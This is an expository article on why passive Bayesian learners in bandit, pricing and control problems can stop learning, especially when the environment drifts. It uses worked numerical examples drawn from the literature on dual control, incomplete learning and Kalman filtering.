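# When passive Bayesian updating fails in a changing environment

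## What does it mean to learn passively in a changing world?

Passive learning means updating beliefs from the outcomes of actions that the learner chose only for their expected immediate reward. Deliberate exploration, by contrast, means taking an action that looks worse now because its outcome is informative. Statisticians, control engineers, economists and machine learning researchers have all studied when a learner can do without exploration. The question gets harder when the environment drifts, that is, when the quantities behind the rewards change over time. A passive learner gets information only about the actions it already favors, so it may miss changes that affect other actions.

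A shop orders 50 loaves every morning and sells out by closing time. Demand was once about 50 and has since risen to 80. The till shows 50 sales, as it would if demand had risen to 60 or 200, so the shop can't tell whether a larger order would have sold too. It could find out by ordering more, but some of the bread might go stale. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, use a store like this to explain the drawback of relying on on-policy data, the outcomes of the actions that the policy in use chooses. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Restart*, study ordering when demand drifts and sell-outs hide part of it, and note that the hidden demand makes the drift harder to track.

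A long run of sell-outs suggests that demand is above 50, and an attentive shopkeeper might order more for that reason alone, without intending to experiment. *The Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in the Newsvendor Problem* analyzes a Bayesian retailer of this kind, whose demand distribution never changes. A retailer who optimizes each order on its own almost surely ends up with the right one, and usually loses very little compared with a retailer who orders extra in order to learn. So the shop in the example stays stuck only if it treats its sales as demand, or if its model implies that the results of small orders carry no information about large ones. A product that the shop never stocks can't sell out, so the shop gets no such hint about its demand.

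### Bandits and dynamic regret

The standard abstract version of this is the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several actions, called arms, and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. Suppose the shop has one display and fills it each week with product A or product B. It sees that week's profit on the displayed product and nothing about the other.

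Researchers mostly score a learner in a drifting bandit by its dynamic regret, the total reward it loses compared with always taking the action that is best at that moment. Suppose a shop displays one of two products each week. Product A earns 12 every week for a hundred weeks, while product B earns 8 a week for the first fifty weeks and 15 a week for the last fifty. A shop that displays A throughout earns 1,200. Its dynamic regret is 150, because it missed 3 a week for the last fifty weeks. An older measure compares the shop with the best fixed action. Displaying B throughout would have earned only 1,150, so by that measure the shop has lost nothing, and its failure to switch to B, the kind of failure at issue here, doesn't show up.

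### The passive learner and the forward-looking one

The simplest passive rule is certainty equivalence, which means acting as if the current best estimate were the truth. In the two-product bandit, this means displaying the product with the higher estimated profit. More cautious rules exist, but they don't seek out information either. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes a controller that acts less forcefully the less sure it is of its effects. This avoids some bad mistakes, but the controller gets the least information when it is most uncertain, and it can stop learning entirely.

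A passive learner can apply Bayes' rule perfectly to every outcome it sees, but it chooses actions without considering what they will teach it. A forward-looking Bayesian values each action by adding the reward it expects now to the reward it expects from all its later choices, given what the action will have taught it by then. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, write the same sum in terms of costs. The passive learner leaves out the second term. If that term is the same for every action, the two agents choose alike.

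Otherwise the forward-looking agent may or may not explore. Parikh and colleagues cite the classical result that free evidence never has negative expected value for a coherent Bayesian, though this can fail if the Bayesian's model is wrong. But evidence about B costs the profit that A would have earned that week, and if the shop is about to close for good, no discovery about B will recover that profit.

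The distinction goes back to *Dual control theory. I* (Feldbaum, 1960), which introduced dual control. An action both steers the system and changes what the controller will know later. Rantzer, in *Dual Control Revisited*, describes dual control as "probing as well as directing". *Adaptive Dual Control Methods* (Tse, 1974) separates "accidental" learning, a by-product of control, from "deliberate" learning, which the controller plans.

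*Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) simulates a controller that has two moves to keep a quantity near zero. Each push shifts the quantity by the size of the push times an unknown factor, b. In one of the paper's seven cases, the best prior estimate of b is 0. A certainty-equivalent controller acts as if b were exactly 0, and because pushing adds to the cost, it does not push. It therefore learns nothing about b, and its estimate is still 0 at the second move. Its average cost over 10,000 runs was 24.10. The best first push, 1.67, cut the average cost to 17.60, about 27 percent less, because the controller could then use what it had learned about b to choose its second push.

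This was the extreme case. In five of the other six, the best first push was smaller than the certainty-equivalent one, because pushing hard when b is poorly known adds risk, and that risk outweighed the value of the information gained. Also, b never changes. Even without drift, a learner can settle permanently on a wrong estimate because its actions have stopped yielding information. The literature calls this incomplete learning.

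The forward-looking rule is better by construction, but people settle for passive learning mostly because nobody can compute that rule. Tse wrote in 1974 that Feldbaum's solution could not be computed numerically in most situations. Wang and colleagues work with about the simplest model that still has a dual effect, with one unknown number and no dynamics, and even there the optimal rule generally has no closed form.

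### Predict, then update

In a changing world, Bayesian updating also needs a drift model, which is the learner's assumption about how the relevant quantities change between observations. The learner first uses the drift model to predict the current quantities from its old belief, then updates that prediction on what it observes.

The scalar Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity through noisy measurements, makes this concrete. Let the learner's belief about an action's average reward be a bell curve with mean m and variance P. Under a random-walk drift model, the true average moves each period by a random amount with mean zero and variance q. The prediction step therefore leaves m alone and raises the variance from P to P + q. If the learner then takes the action and sees a reward y, with noise of variance r, it updates as follows:

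- K = (P + q) / (P + q + r)
- new mean = m + K(y − m)
- new variance = (1 − K)(P + q)

The gain, K, is the fraction of the prediction error that the learner adds to its estimate. It is high when the learner is unsure of its estimate and low when the measurement is noisy.

Suppose the shop's belief about product A has mean 10 and variance 3, with q = 1 and r = 4. The prediction step raises the variance to 4. The shop then displays A and earns 14. The gain is 4/(4 + 4) = 1/2, so the estimate moves halfway from 10 to 14, reaching 12, and the variance falls to 2.

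Product B starts the week with mean 8 and the same variance of 3. Prediction raises the variance to 4, and it stays there at the end of the week because the shop has no observation of B to update on. In the model of Wang and colleagues, where the size of the input u determines how much an observation reveals, the update takes the variance from P to P/(1 + Pu²). If u is 0, the variance does not change. Because the unknown quantity in their model is fixed, an idle learner's uncertainty stays the same. If the quantity drifts, that uncertainty grows steadily.

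If the shop displays A every week, A's variance settles at about 1.56 with these numbers rather than shrinking to zero. At that point, each week's observation removes as much uncertainty as each week's drift adds. Feldbaum (1962), in *On optimal control of Markov processes*, described this balance for systems that change at random, where an optimal controller stores new information while its obsolete information degrades. In the Kalman filter, q determines how fast old information degrades, so the larger q is, the less weight an old observation keeps.

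### Beliefs about an action nobody takes

As long as the shop ignores B, the belief about B changes only according to the drift model. Under the random walk, the mean stays at 8 and the variance grows by 1 a week without limit.

A mean-reverting drift model, which assumes that the quantity wanders but tends to return to a long-run average, gives a different answer. *Non-Stationary Learning of Neural Networks with Automatic Soft Parameter Reset* (Galashov, Titsias and colleagues, 2024) uses a model of this kind for neural network weights, and the same arithmetic applies to a product. If B's long-run average is 11, its long-run variance is 9, and 90 percent of any gap from the average remains after each week, then prediction changes the mean m to 0.9m + 0.1 × 11 and the variance P to 0.81P + 0.19 × 9.

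| Weeks since the shop last displayed B | Random walk: mean | Random walk: variance | Mean-reverting: mean | Mean-reverting: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 8.3 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 8 | 13 | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| 50 | 8 | 53 | 11.0 | 9.0 |

After fifty weeks, the mean-reverting learner's low estimate of B has in effect returned to what it would be for any untried product of that type. If the estimate for A fell below 11, even a passive shop would go back to B.

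Just after the first week, with A at 12 and B at 8, the random-walk learner gives B about a 5 percent chance of being the better product. After a hundred weeks without a trial of B, and with A's estimate still at 12, that chance has risen to about 35 percent. The learner still displays A, because a passive learner compares only expected rewards, and 12 is more than 8. It is right to increase its variance for B, but that variance doesn't affect which product it displays. A forward-looking Bayesian with the same belief would have good reason to try B for a week, provided enough weeks remained to use the result.

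Neither drift model is right in general. Control theorists have long had both. In Tse's 1974 formulation, the random parameters can follow a random walk or revert to a mean, depending on one known matrix. The choice matters far more for B than for A, because a stream of new profits will soon correct a poor assumption for A, while the belief for B depends entirely on the assumption.

### A wrong drift model and missing data

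A passive learner in a drifting world can go wrong in two quite different ways, which people often confuse. It may have the data it needs but misinterpret them because its drift model is wrong, or it may not have those data.

The most common wrong drift model assumes no drift, and so treats old data as current. Suppose a learner has watched A for a hundred weeks and estimates its profit by a plain average, assuming the true value is fixed. If that value then jumps by 10, ten weeks later only 10 of the learner's 110 observations come from after the jump, so on average its estimate has moved 9 percent of the way to the new value. A Kalman filter with the settings above, which has a long-run gain of about 0.39, moves about 99 percent of the way in the same ten weeks from the same data. Galashov and colleagues make the same point with a toy example in which observations arrive whatever the learner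 does. After a change, a posterior that has grown very confident moves slowly, while one that the drift model has already widened moves fast.

Forgetting is a disadvantage if A's profit never changes, because the plain average gets better every week while the Kalman filter's variance stays at 1.56. Galashov and colleagues therefore estimate the amount of drift from the data as it arrives, so that the learner can stop forgetting when the environment isn't changing.

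*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem of stale data with a bandit whose success rates drift. Thompson sampling draws one plausible value for each arm from its current belief and plays the arm with the highest draw. It is not passive, since uncertain arms sometimes get a high draw and are played. The tutorial compares two versions. The ordinary version counts every past success and failure equally, regardless of age. The other moves each arm's belief 1 percent of the way back toward a long-run distribution every period, then adds the new result for the arm it played. Averaged over 10,000 simulations, the ordinary version gets worse as the system drifts, while the other tracks the changes reasonably well. Neither version's per-period regret, measured against the best arm at the time, falls to zero, and no method's could, because the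 success rates keep changing.

The gap comes from how much evidence each version accumulates. At a decay of 1 percent, the forgetful version never holds more than the equivalent of about a hundred observations for an arm, so recent results always count for something. In the ordinary version, evidence accumulates without limit, so each new result matters less than the one before. The tutorial also describes a cruder fix with a similar effect, which is to drop every observation older than a fixed number of periods.

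However, the improvement in this experiment probably comes partly from better inference and partly from collecting different data, and the comparison does not separate the two. Forgetting widens the beliefs about arms the method has rarely tried lately, so a method that samples from its beliefs will try those arms more often. A passive learner with the same forgetting rule would get the full benefit of better inference, but would benefit from different data only to the extent that the rule changed which arm had the highest estimated mean.

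Missing data are a separate problem, which no inference rule can fix. Suppose B's profit is now either 5 or 15. As long as the shop displays A, and A's profit is unrelated to B's, each week's takings are equally likely under both hypotheses. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of those likelihoods, which is 1, so the odds stay where the drift model put them. Displaying A is therefore an uninformative action with respect to B, meaning that its outcome has the same distribution under every hypothesis still being considered.

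A model that links the products can get around this. If A and B sell to the same customers, a jump in A's profit is evidence about B. But this inference depends on the link, which the shop must have got from something other than its recent sales. In hidden drift, a change makes an action best in a situation where the current policy does not take it. Which cases of hidden drift a passive learner can work out from its own data depends on how far such links extend.

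The two failures also look different to the learner. If its drift model is wrong, A keeps earning more than forecast, week after week, and anyone who checks the forecasts will notice. A learner that is missing data can forecast A perfectly for years while B overtakes A. This makes it easy to apply the wrong fix. A shop that suspects it has fallen behind the market might raise q to forget faster. Its estimate of A then gets noisier, but under a random walk its estimate of B stays at 8. It will find out about B only if the added noise happens to push its estimate of A below 8 one week.

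## Why can a passive learner settle on a wrong answer even when nothing changes?

Suppose a shop displays one of two products each day. Product A sells with probability 0.5 and product B with probability 0.6, and these chances never change. The shop tries each product for one day, then always displays the one with the higher average daily sales. If A sells on its trial day and B doesn't, A's average starts at 1 and B's at 0. A's average then falls toward 0.5, but it can't reach 0 because it includes one sale. B's average stays at 0 because the shop never displays B again. The shop therefore has a 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent, chance of displaying the worse product forever.

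Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, describe a version of this as the classic failure of the greedy algorithm, which always picks the arm with the best current estimate. The algorithm corrects overestimates more reliably than underestimates. If a shop overrates a product and displays it, the sales soon bring the estimate down, but a shop may stop displaying a product it underrates and then get no sales data that could raise the estimate.

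Starting with more than one trial of each arm may reduce this risk only slowly. For the learner to abandon B for good, B's average only has to come out a little low and A's has to stay above it from then on. That is much more likely than B failing all of ten trials, which has a chance of about 1 in 10,000. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) proved in *Bandit Social Learning* that when two arms are too close for N initial trials of each to separate them, the chance of never returning to the better one shrinks no faster than 1/√N. On that bound, a hundred times as much initial data might cut the risk only tenfold.

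An accurate prior doesn't remove the problem either. The same paper considers a passive Bayesian whose prior is exactly the distribution that the two arms' average rewards are drawn from, with both averages between 0 and 1. The chance that this learner never tries the arm with the lower prior mean, however long it continues, is at least the gap between the two prior means. If those means are 0.6 and 0.5, the chance is at least 10 percent.

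Let Z be the learner's estimate of how much better the first arm is, starting at 0.1. A Bayesian can't expect its own estimate to move in a particular direction, so Z averages 0.1 across all possible runs when measured just before the learner first tries the second arm or, if it never does, at the end. In runs where the learner tries the second arm, Z has by then fallen to 0 or below. In the others, Z is at most 1. The average can therefore be 0.1 only if the learner never tries the second arm in at least 10 percent of runs. This does no harm in the runs where the second arm really is worse. But if the prior gives every combination of the two arms' averages some minimum density, the second arm is better in enough of these runs that expected regret grows in proportion to time.

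Users who plan a few choices ahead can still settle on the wrong arm. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models a stream of users who each make a fixed number of choices, m. Each user sees all earlier results and plans those m choices optimally, but doesn't care about later users. Such a user may try the arm that looks worse, since an early success could improve the remaining choices. But if each try carries a small penalty and users are free to skip a turn, there is always some chance that users as a group give up on the better arm. After enough early failures, even m − 1 successes in a row wouldn't make that arm look better than its rival, so no user finds it worth a try. The paper's lower bound on the chance of giving up on the better arm shrinks exponentially as m grows. How fast the true chance shrinks is an open question.

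Slivkins and colleagues also give a general test for when greedy learning fails, for problems with finitely many arms and finitely many candidate models. The learner acts on whichever model fits its data best. They call a false model a decoy if the arm it ranks best is not truly the best but it gives that arm's reward correctly. For the shop above, "A sells half the time and B a fifth of the time" is a decoy. A shop that believes it will display A, and A does sell half the time, so the shop sees no evidence against its belief. If the candidates include a decoy, a learner that starts with one observation of each arm has some chance of getting stuck on it forever. Expected regret grows only logarithmically when there is no decoy.

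### When it is optimal to stop learning

A learner that plans over an infinite future can also stop experimenting too soon if it discounts later rewards. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, treated a seller's choice among a few prices as a bandit problem. Even a seller who follows the optimal policy has a positive probability of never identifying the best price. The term "incomplete learning" goes back to this result.

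Suppose a shop chooses each week between two products. Product A reliably earns 10 a week. Product B earns either 12 or 5 a week, and the shop would learn which by trying it for one week. The shop values each week's profit at 90 percent of the previous week's, and believes with probability p that B earns 12. If B is good, the shop gains 2 a week from now on, which is worth 20 in total today. If B is bad, the trial costs 5. Trying B is therefore worthwhile if 20p exceeds 5(1 − p), which means p must be above 20 percent. A shop that starts below 20 percent should never try B, even though B may be the better product.

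If B's weekly profit is noisy, a single trial reveals less and the cut-off is higher. A shop that starts above the cut-off might then try B, have several bad weeks and rightly give up on a product that would have earned 12.

Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied a much broader class of problems with discounting. Under general conditions the learner's beliefs settle down, but not necessarily on the truth. A learner who follows the optimal policy learns everything in some cases but not in others. Easley and Kiefer (1989), in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, added that a learner can always get arbitrarily close to the optimal value while still learning every parameter that the data can identify. This is possible because exploration that starts late enough barely reduces the present value of a discounting learner's rewards.

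The passive learner fails for a different reason. In the example, a passive shop tries B only if B's expected profit this week, 12p + 5(1 − p), is above 10, so p must be above 71 percent. That cut-off is the same however long the shop will stay open. An optimal learner's cut-off falls as it becomes more patient. If the shop values each week's profit at 99 percent of the previous week's, it should try B whenever p is above about 2.4 percent. A passive learner can therefore stop when further information costs little and is very valuable, whereas an optimal learner stops only when the information isn't worth its cost.

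### A seller stuck at an uninformative price

In these bandits, the learner gets stuck because it has dropped an arm. A seller who can charge any price may instead get stuck on an uninformative price. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, analyze a seller who quotes a price p to each customer in turn and sees only whether they buy. The seller knows that one of two demand curves is true, but not which. In their main example, the chance of a sale is either 1.4 − 0.9p (the steep curve) or 0.8 − 0.3p (the flat curve). With no production costs, the best price is 0.78 if the steep curve is true and 1.33 if the flat one is.

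The curves cross at a price of 1, where both give a 50 percent chance of a sale, so that price is uninformative.

The seller prices myopically, choosing the price that maximizes expected revenue from the next customer. If q is the seller's probability that the flat curve is true, that price is (1.4 − 0.6q)/(1.8 − 1.2q), which rises from 0.78 to 1.33 as q rises from 0 to 1. It equals 1 when q is two thirds. A seller with that belief charges 1, learns nothing, and so keeps charging 1. The seller loses 6 to 8 percent of the revenue available from each customer, depending on which curve is true.

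Beliefs move toward two thirds and slow down as they approach it. At q = 0.5 the price is about 0.92, and a customer who doesn't buy raises q to 0.528. At q = 0.65 the price is 0.99, where the curves differ by little more than half a percentage point, and the same event raises q only to 0.653. Harrison and colleagues prove that with linear curves, the belief can never jump over the sticking point. So if the flat curve is true, a seller who starts at 50 percent can't become certain of it and is sure to end up stuck at two thirds. If the steep curve is true, their formula gives a 50 percent chance of the same outcome.

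A cruder seller would do better here. If they always charged the best price for whichever curve currently fit better, they would only charge 0.78 or 1.33. The curves differ at both prices, so this seller would eventually learn which one is true. The Bayesian seller gets stuck because averaging the two curves leads to a compromise price where they happen to agree.

The shape of the demand curves also matters. In a second example, with S-shaped curves, the myopic price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the belief passes 54 percent. The jump skips the uninformative price of 0.95, so the passive seller learns the truth exponentially fast.

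Harrison and colleagues measure losses in customers, with one unit equal to the average profit per customer of a seller who knows the true curve. In simulations of the linear example, the passive seller had lost about 27 units after 500 customers, and the loss kept growing in proportion to their number. They tested two small changes to the policy:

- The seller prices myopically but never charges a price too close to 1. With a minimum distance of 0.2, the total loss leveled off at about 7 units, even after 10,000 customers. With a minimum distance of 0.05, it leveled off at about 40.
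- The seller prices myopically unless q is close to two thirds, and in that case charges a fixed test price. With a test price of 0.5, used whenever q was within 0.3 of two thirds, the loss after 2,000 customers was about 4 units.

Both changes keep the total loss below a fixed limit however many customers arrive. Both make the seller experiment deliberately, but only where learning would otherwise stall. The test price matters because testing at a price of 1 reveals nothing, and doing so under the same rule raised the loss to about 144 units. The seller also has to know where the uninformative price is, which is easy with two candidate curves and harder with many. The paper suggests generalizing the second change by experimenting whenever learning slows down.

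### How a small control freezes the estimate

Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, find a similar trap when the unknown quantity can take any value. The learner chooses a control x and observes

y = θx + noise,

where θ is unknown and fixed. One of their applications is medical dosing. There, x could be the difference between a new dose and a standard dose with a known effect, and θ the patients' responsiveness. If the physician prescribes the standard dose, x is 0 and the outcome carries no information about θ.

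In the first example, θ is 2.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. The learner starts with x = 1. It then applies certainty equivalence, estimating θ by least squares and setting x to the estimate minus 1. It should end up with an estimate of 2.5 and x = 1.5.

Keskin and Zeevi simulated 2,000 runs of 10,000 periods each. In about 20 percent of them, the estimate converged to 1 instead of the true value. When they extended the runs to 30,000 periods, the same 20 percent were still at 1.

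If the estimate is 1, the control x is 0 and y is pure noise. The least-squares estimate is the sum of all the products xy divided by the sum of all the squares x², so a period with x = 0 adds nothing to either sum. The estimate stays at 1, and the next control is 0 again. The controller that Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated began at a point like this, whereas the learner here starts with an informative control and gets stuck by bad luck. Its first estimate equals its first observation, which has about a 12 percent chance of landing within 0.5 of the false value.

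An estimate near 1 is almost as bad as one exactly at 1. At an estimate of 2, the control is 1, and the true average response differs from the learner's forecast by 0.5. It takes about 36 observations at that control before the noise in their average is as small as this difference. At an estimate of 1.1, the control is 0.1 and the difference is only 0.14, so it takes about 460 observations, and at 1.01 it takes about 40,000. A small control gives a weak signal that barely moves the estimate, so the next control is small too.

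Slow learning might still get there in the end, so Keskin and Zeevi need a criterion for when it does. The error in the estimate is

(sum of x × noise) / (sum of x²).

The denominator is a sum that measures how much information the learner has collected. They prove that the estimate converges to the true θ if this sum grows without limit, and to the uninformative value, which is 1 here, if it doesn't. If the sum stays finite, the controls must shrink to 0, and the control is 0 only when the estimate is 1.

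Learning can fail even if the controls are never exactly 0. Suppose they follow a fixed schedule that doesn't depend on what the learner observes. If the control in period t shrinks like 1/√t, the sum of squares is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on. This sum grows without limit, so the learner eventually finds θ. If the control shrinks like 1/t, the sum never exceeds about 1.64. With this much noise, the typical error then stays at about 2.3 or more, however long the learner continues.

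The same failure can occur with other numbers. Keskin and Zeevi prove that, in this linear model with normally distributed noise, the estimate has a positive probability of converging to the uninformative value when the true θ is fixed at any other value. This holds for every control rule under which the control always rises or always falls as the estimate rises, at a rate bounded above and bounded away from zero.

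Prior knowledge can prevent the learner from settling on a wrong answer. If the learner knew from the start that θ was at least 1.5 and restricted its estimates to that range, its control would never fall below 0.5 after the first period, the sum of squares would grow without limit, and the estimate would converge to the truth without any deliberate exploration. If the learner lacks that knowledge, changes in θ might still move its estimate away from the wrong value. Keskin and Zeevi examine this possibility by letting θ drift in the same model.

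## Does change in the world free a learner that has stopped learning?

A learner that has settled on a wrong estimate gets no correction while the unknown quantity stays fixed. Keskin and Zeevi let θ drift in the model described above to test whether continued change would eventually reveal the error. The learner again sets its control x to its estimate minus 1 and observes y = θx + noise, so when its estimate is 1, x is 0 and it learns nothing. Each row of the table covers 2,000 simulated runs of 10,000 periods.

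| How θ moves | Runs that got stuck at 1 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2.5 | about 20% |
| Cycles between 2.5 and 4.5, changing by 0.001 a period | about 20% |
| Random walk from near 0, with a typical step of 1 | about 45% |
| Rises ever more slowly, from 3.4 to 9.6 | under 4% |
| Rises much faster, from 3 to 201 | under 5% |

No learner that had stopped learning started again when the parameter cycled. Keskin and Zeevi prove that this failure isn't specific to the numbers used. If θ stays within fixed bounds, and from some point on stays at least a certain distance above the uninformative value, the estimate still has a positive probability of converging to that value.

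The other 80 percent of runs in the cycling example don't track θ well either. The estimator never discounts old data, so it ends up near the average of the cycle, about 3.5, while θ is at 4.5 in the last period. Unlike the runs stuck at 1, though, these runs have only the familiar problem of a wrong drift model, and a learner that forgot old data faster would do better.

### Why moving the parameter is not like moving the control

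Each new observation changes the least-squares estimate by

[x²(θ − estimate) + x × noise] / S,

where S is the sum of all squared controls so far. The parameter enters only through the first term, where x² multiplies it. Suppose the estimate is 1.01, so that x is 0.01. The first term is then about 0.00015 if θ is 2.5 and about 0.00035 if θ is 4.5. The noise term is typically about 0.03, around a hundred times larger. The learner has almost no chance of noticing that θ has moved.

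Moving the control has a much bigger effect. If x goes from 0.01 to 1, the first term grows by a factor of ten thousand and the noise term by only a hundred. Keskin and Zeevi find that the learner can't get stuck if the sum of the controls' squared deviations from the uninformative control grows in proportion to time, but that it still can if the sum of the parameter's squared deviations from the uninformative estimate grows at that rate.

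Slow drift also tends to come too late to free a stuck learner. In the runs with θ fixed at 2.5, the mean squared error of the learners that found the truth fell roughly like 1/t. For those that got stuck at 1, the mean squared distance from 1 fell exponentially, by a factor of more than 20,000 every thousand periods. That is how long θ takes to move by 1 in the cycling example.

### Direction and speed

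The random walk moves much faster and has no bounds, yet it gave the worst result. It keeps returning to values near 1, where even a learner with a perfect estimate would choose a nearly uninformative control, so the learner can get stuck on each return. The 45 percent isn't strictly comparable with the 20 percent, because this θ starts close to 1. Keskin and Zeevi also plot only one path of θ for this example, so the result probably depends on that path.

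A parameter that moves steadily away from 1 helps. As the estimate follows it, the control grows, the signal gets stronger relative to the noise, and a run of bad luck becomes less likely to bring the estimate back. This protects learners from getting stuck but does little for those already stuck. In the slow example, the few runs that went wrong had not recovered by the last period, even though θ had risen to 9.6.

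Keskin and Zeevi prove a version of this for a parameter that never falls after some point and whose distance from the uninformative value grows like the square root of log t. If the parameter starts far enough from that value and its path stays between two sufficiently close bounds, the relative error eventually stays below any chosen level ε with probability at least 1 − ε.

The slow example is meant to illustrate this theorem, but it falls far short of the theorem's stated conditions. In the example, θ − 1 is the square root of 8 log(t + 1). For an accuracy of 5 percent with the same noise and control rule, the theorem requires replacing the 8 with a number above 400, which puts θ near 18 from the first period. A parameter that far from 1 would hardly ever trap a learner even if it never changed. The simulation is hard to interpret for a similar reason. θ reaches 7.1 by period 100, and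 without a comparison run with θ fixed at about 7, it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from θ's movement and how much from its distance from 1.

A learner that keeps track of θ may do so only loosely. In the fast example, θ − 1 is 2√t, and the estimator averages over the whole past, though it gives more weight to recent periods because their controls are larger. A short calculation shows that if the learner avoids the trap, its estimate settles about 20 percent below θ. When θ reaches 201, the estimate is about 161.

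Bounded movement usually doesn't help, but it can in one case. Keskin and Zeevi also let θ switch between 0.8 and 1.2, on either side of the uninformative value of 1, with each spell twice as long as the last. With very little noise, the estimate keeps swinging and never settles at 1, though it gets as close as 1.015.

### A shorter memory instead of exploration

Keskin and Zeevi's remedy changes how the learner estimates and leaves its control rule alone. The learner divides time into windows and keeps its control constant within each one. At the end of a window, it estimates θ from that window's data only, then sets the next control by certainty equivalence. The less informative the new control is, the longer the next window lasts. In the linear model, the window ends once

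(periods in the window) × x² ≥ ν × log(total periods so far),

where ν is a constant that the learner fixes in advance.

Suppose θ is 2.5 and bad luck has brought the control down to 0.1 after 200 periods. With ν at 250, as in the paper's simulations, the next window lasts about 317,000 periods. By the end of the window, the noise has averaged out enough that the new estimate is typically within about 0.05 of the truth, and the control jumps to about 1.5 in a single step. The ordinary learner can't do this, because its early bad draws stay in its sums forever and its control can keep shrinking while it collects data. A smaller ν shortens the window but makes the estimate less accurate. With ν at 1, the window lasts about 680 periods and the typical error is 1.15.

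The paper proves three guarantees for this method:

- The estimate has zero probability of converging to the uninformative value if there is some band around that value that θ eventually never falls below, and in which it spends a vanishing share of its time. The same holds if θ eventually never rises above such a band.
- If θ is fixed at any value other than the uninformative one, the estimate converges to the truth with probability 1.
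- If θ moves away from the uninformative value without limit, along a path that doesn't speed up, the estimate eventually stays within fixed multiples of θ. The tighter the bounds on θ's path, the closer those multiples are to 1.

So a limited memory would keep the learner from getting stuck in the cycling example, but the paper doesn't guarantee how closely the learner would follow the cycle. The theorems don't cover the random walk, where the ordinary rule did worst, because the walk keeps crossing 1. They also don't limit how much the learner loses along the way. In the example above, the learner spends 317,000 periods at a control of 0.1 when the right one is 1.5.

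In simulations with θ fixed at 2.5, more than 95 percent of the limited-memory runs ended with an error below 5 percent. In the slow example, more than 99 percent had an error below 2 percent. But the comparison with the ordinary learner is uneven, because the limited-memory learner begins with 200 observations at a control of 1, while the ordinary one revises its control after a single observation. After 200 observations, the first estimate has a standard error of about 0.2, so when θ is 2.5, an estimate near 1 would be about seven standard errors too low. An ordinary learner with the same start would almost never have got stuck either. The theorems, which allow for a bad start, therefore support a limited memory more strongly than these simulations do.

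Keskin and Zeevi describe the method as free of forced exploration, and the learner never picks a control for the sake of information. But it keeps its current control until it has enough data to trust the change, even when a different one may already look better on its latest data. This delay can hurt performance in the same way that exploration does.

The method also requires that only one number be unknown. If a seller knows neither the intercept nor the slope of a demand line, a window with a constant price reveals only one point on the line, which can't determine both numbers however long the seller waits. When Keskin and Zeevi simulated the ordinary rule in this setting, with a best price of 1.1, the prices settled on various wrong values. The uninformative price in this model is the average of the prices charged so far, so it follows the seller's own prices. Keskin and Zeevi leave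 this case to future research.

### Would a better filter escape?

Least squares gives a learner no reason to doubt an old estimate, so some of the blame might lie with the estimator. A Kalman filter with a random-walk drift model does become less certain with time. Stenlund and Gustafsson, in *Avoiding Windup in Recursive Parameter Estimation*, write out this filter for observations of the form y = θx + noise. After the prediction step has raised the variance to P, the gain is

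K = Px / (Px² + r),

where r is the variance of the noise.

If the estimate is exactly 1, then the control x is 0 and so is K. The observation therefore leaves the estimate at 1, and the next control is 0 again. The variance keeps growing, but this doesn't affect the control because certainty equivalence uses only the mean.

With continuous noise, a learner won't land on exactly 1 by chance, but it may well start there. Bar-Shalom and Tse's certainty-equivalent controller did, because its best prior guess implied that it should do nothing. This is normal for a shop that chooses between separate products, since an ignored product gets a control of exactly zero.

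An estimate close to 1, but not exactly 1, escapes because of noise. Suppose the noise variance is 9, the drift variance is 1, and the control has been at 0.01 for a hundred periods. The variance of the estimate is then close to 100 and the gain is about 0.11, so an ordinary noise draw of 3 moves the estimate by a third, more than thirty times its distance from 1. In practice, noise would have moved the estimate away from 1 well before then. The filter grows more sensitive the longer the estimate stays near the trap, whereas under least squares each observation there moves the estimate very little. The escape doesn't depend on any evidence about θ, but once the control is no longer tiny, new data can correct the estimate.

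A mean-reverting filter moves the estimate away from 1 even when it starts at exactly 1. If its drift model has a long-run average of 2.5 and closes a tenth of the gap each period, prediction alone moves the estimate from 1 to 1.15 in the first period. After ten periods the estimate would be about 2, giving a control of about 1, even if the observations added nothing. This movement comes from the drift model, not from data. The assumed average doesn't have to be correct, but if it were also 1, the estimate would stay at 1.

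### Persistent excitation and wind-up

Control engineers met these problems when they built controllers that estimate a system while running it. Their main condition for reliable tracking is persistent excitation, meaning that the inputs keep varying enough to reveal every unknown parameter. *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (Goel, Bruce and Bernstein, 2020) defines this formally. With one unknown, the sum of the squared inputs over every window of some fixed length must stay between two fixed positive bounds. With several unknowns, the lower bound must hold for every combination of them.

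This condition is stricter than the one for learning a fixed θ, which only requires the sum of squared controls to grow without limit. Information about a fixed θ stays useful, so it can arrive ever more slowly, but it has to keep arriving at a steady rate if θ drifts. A control that shrinks like 1/√t satisfies the weaker condition, and Goel and colleagues give the same schedule as an example that isn't persistently exciting. If θ changes after a million periods, the control is by then 0.001. With a noise standard deviation of 3, a thousand new observations taken alone would estimate the new θ with a standard error of about 95.

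Identifying more unknowns also requires more varied inputs. According to Goel and colleagues, a single sine wave can identify two parameters. A constant input can identify only one, so the seller who keeps the price constant in each window can't separate intercept from slope.

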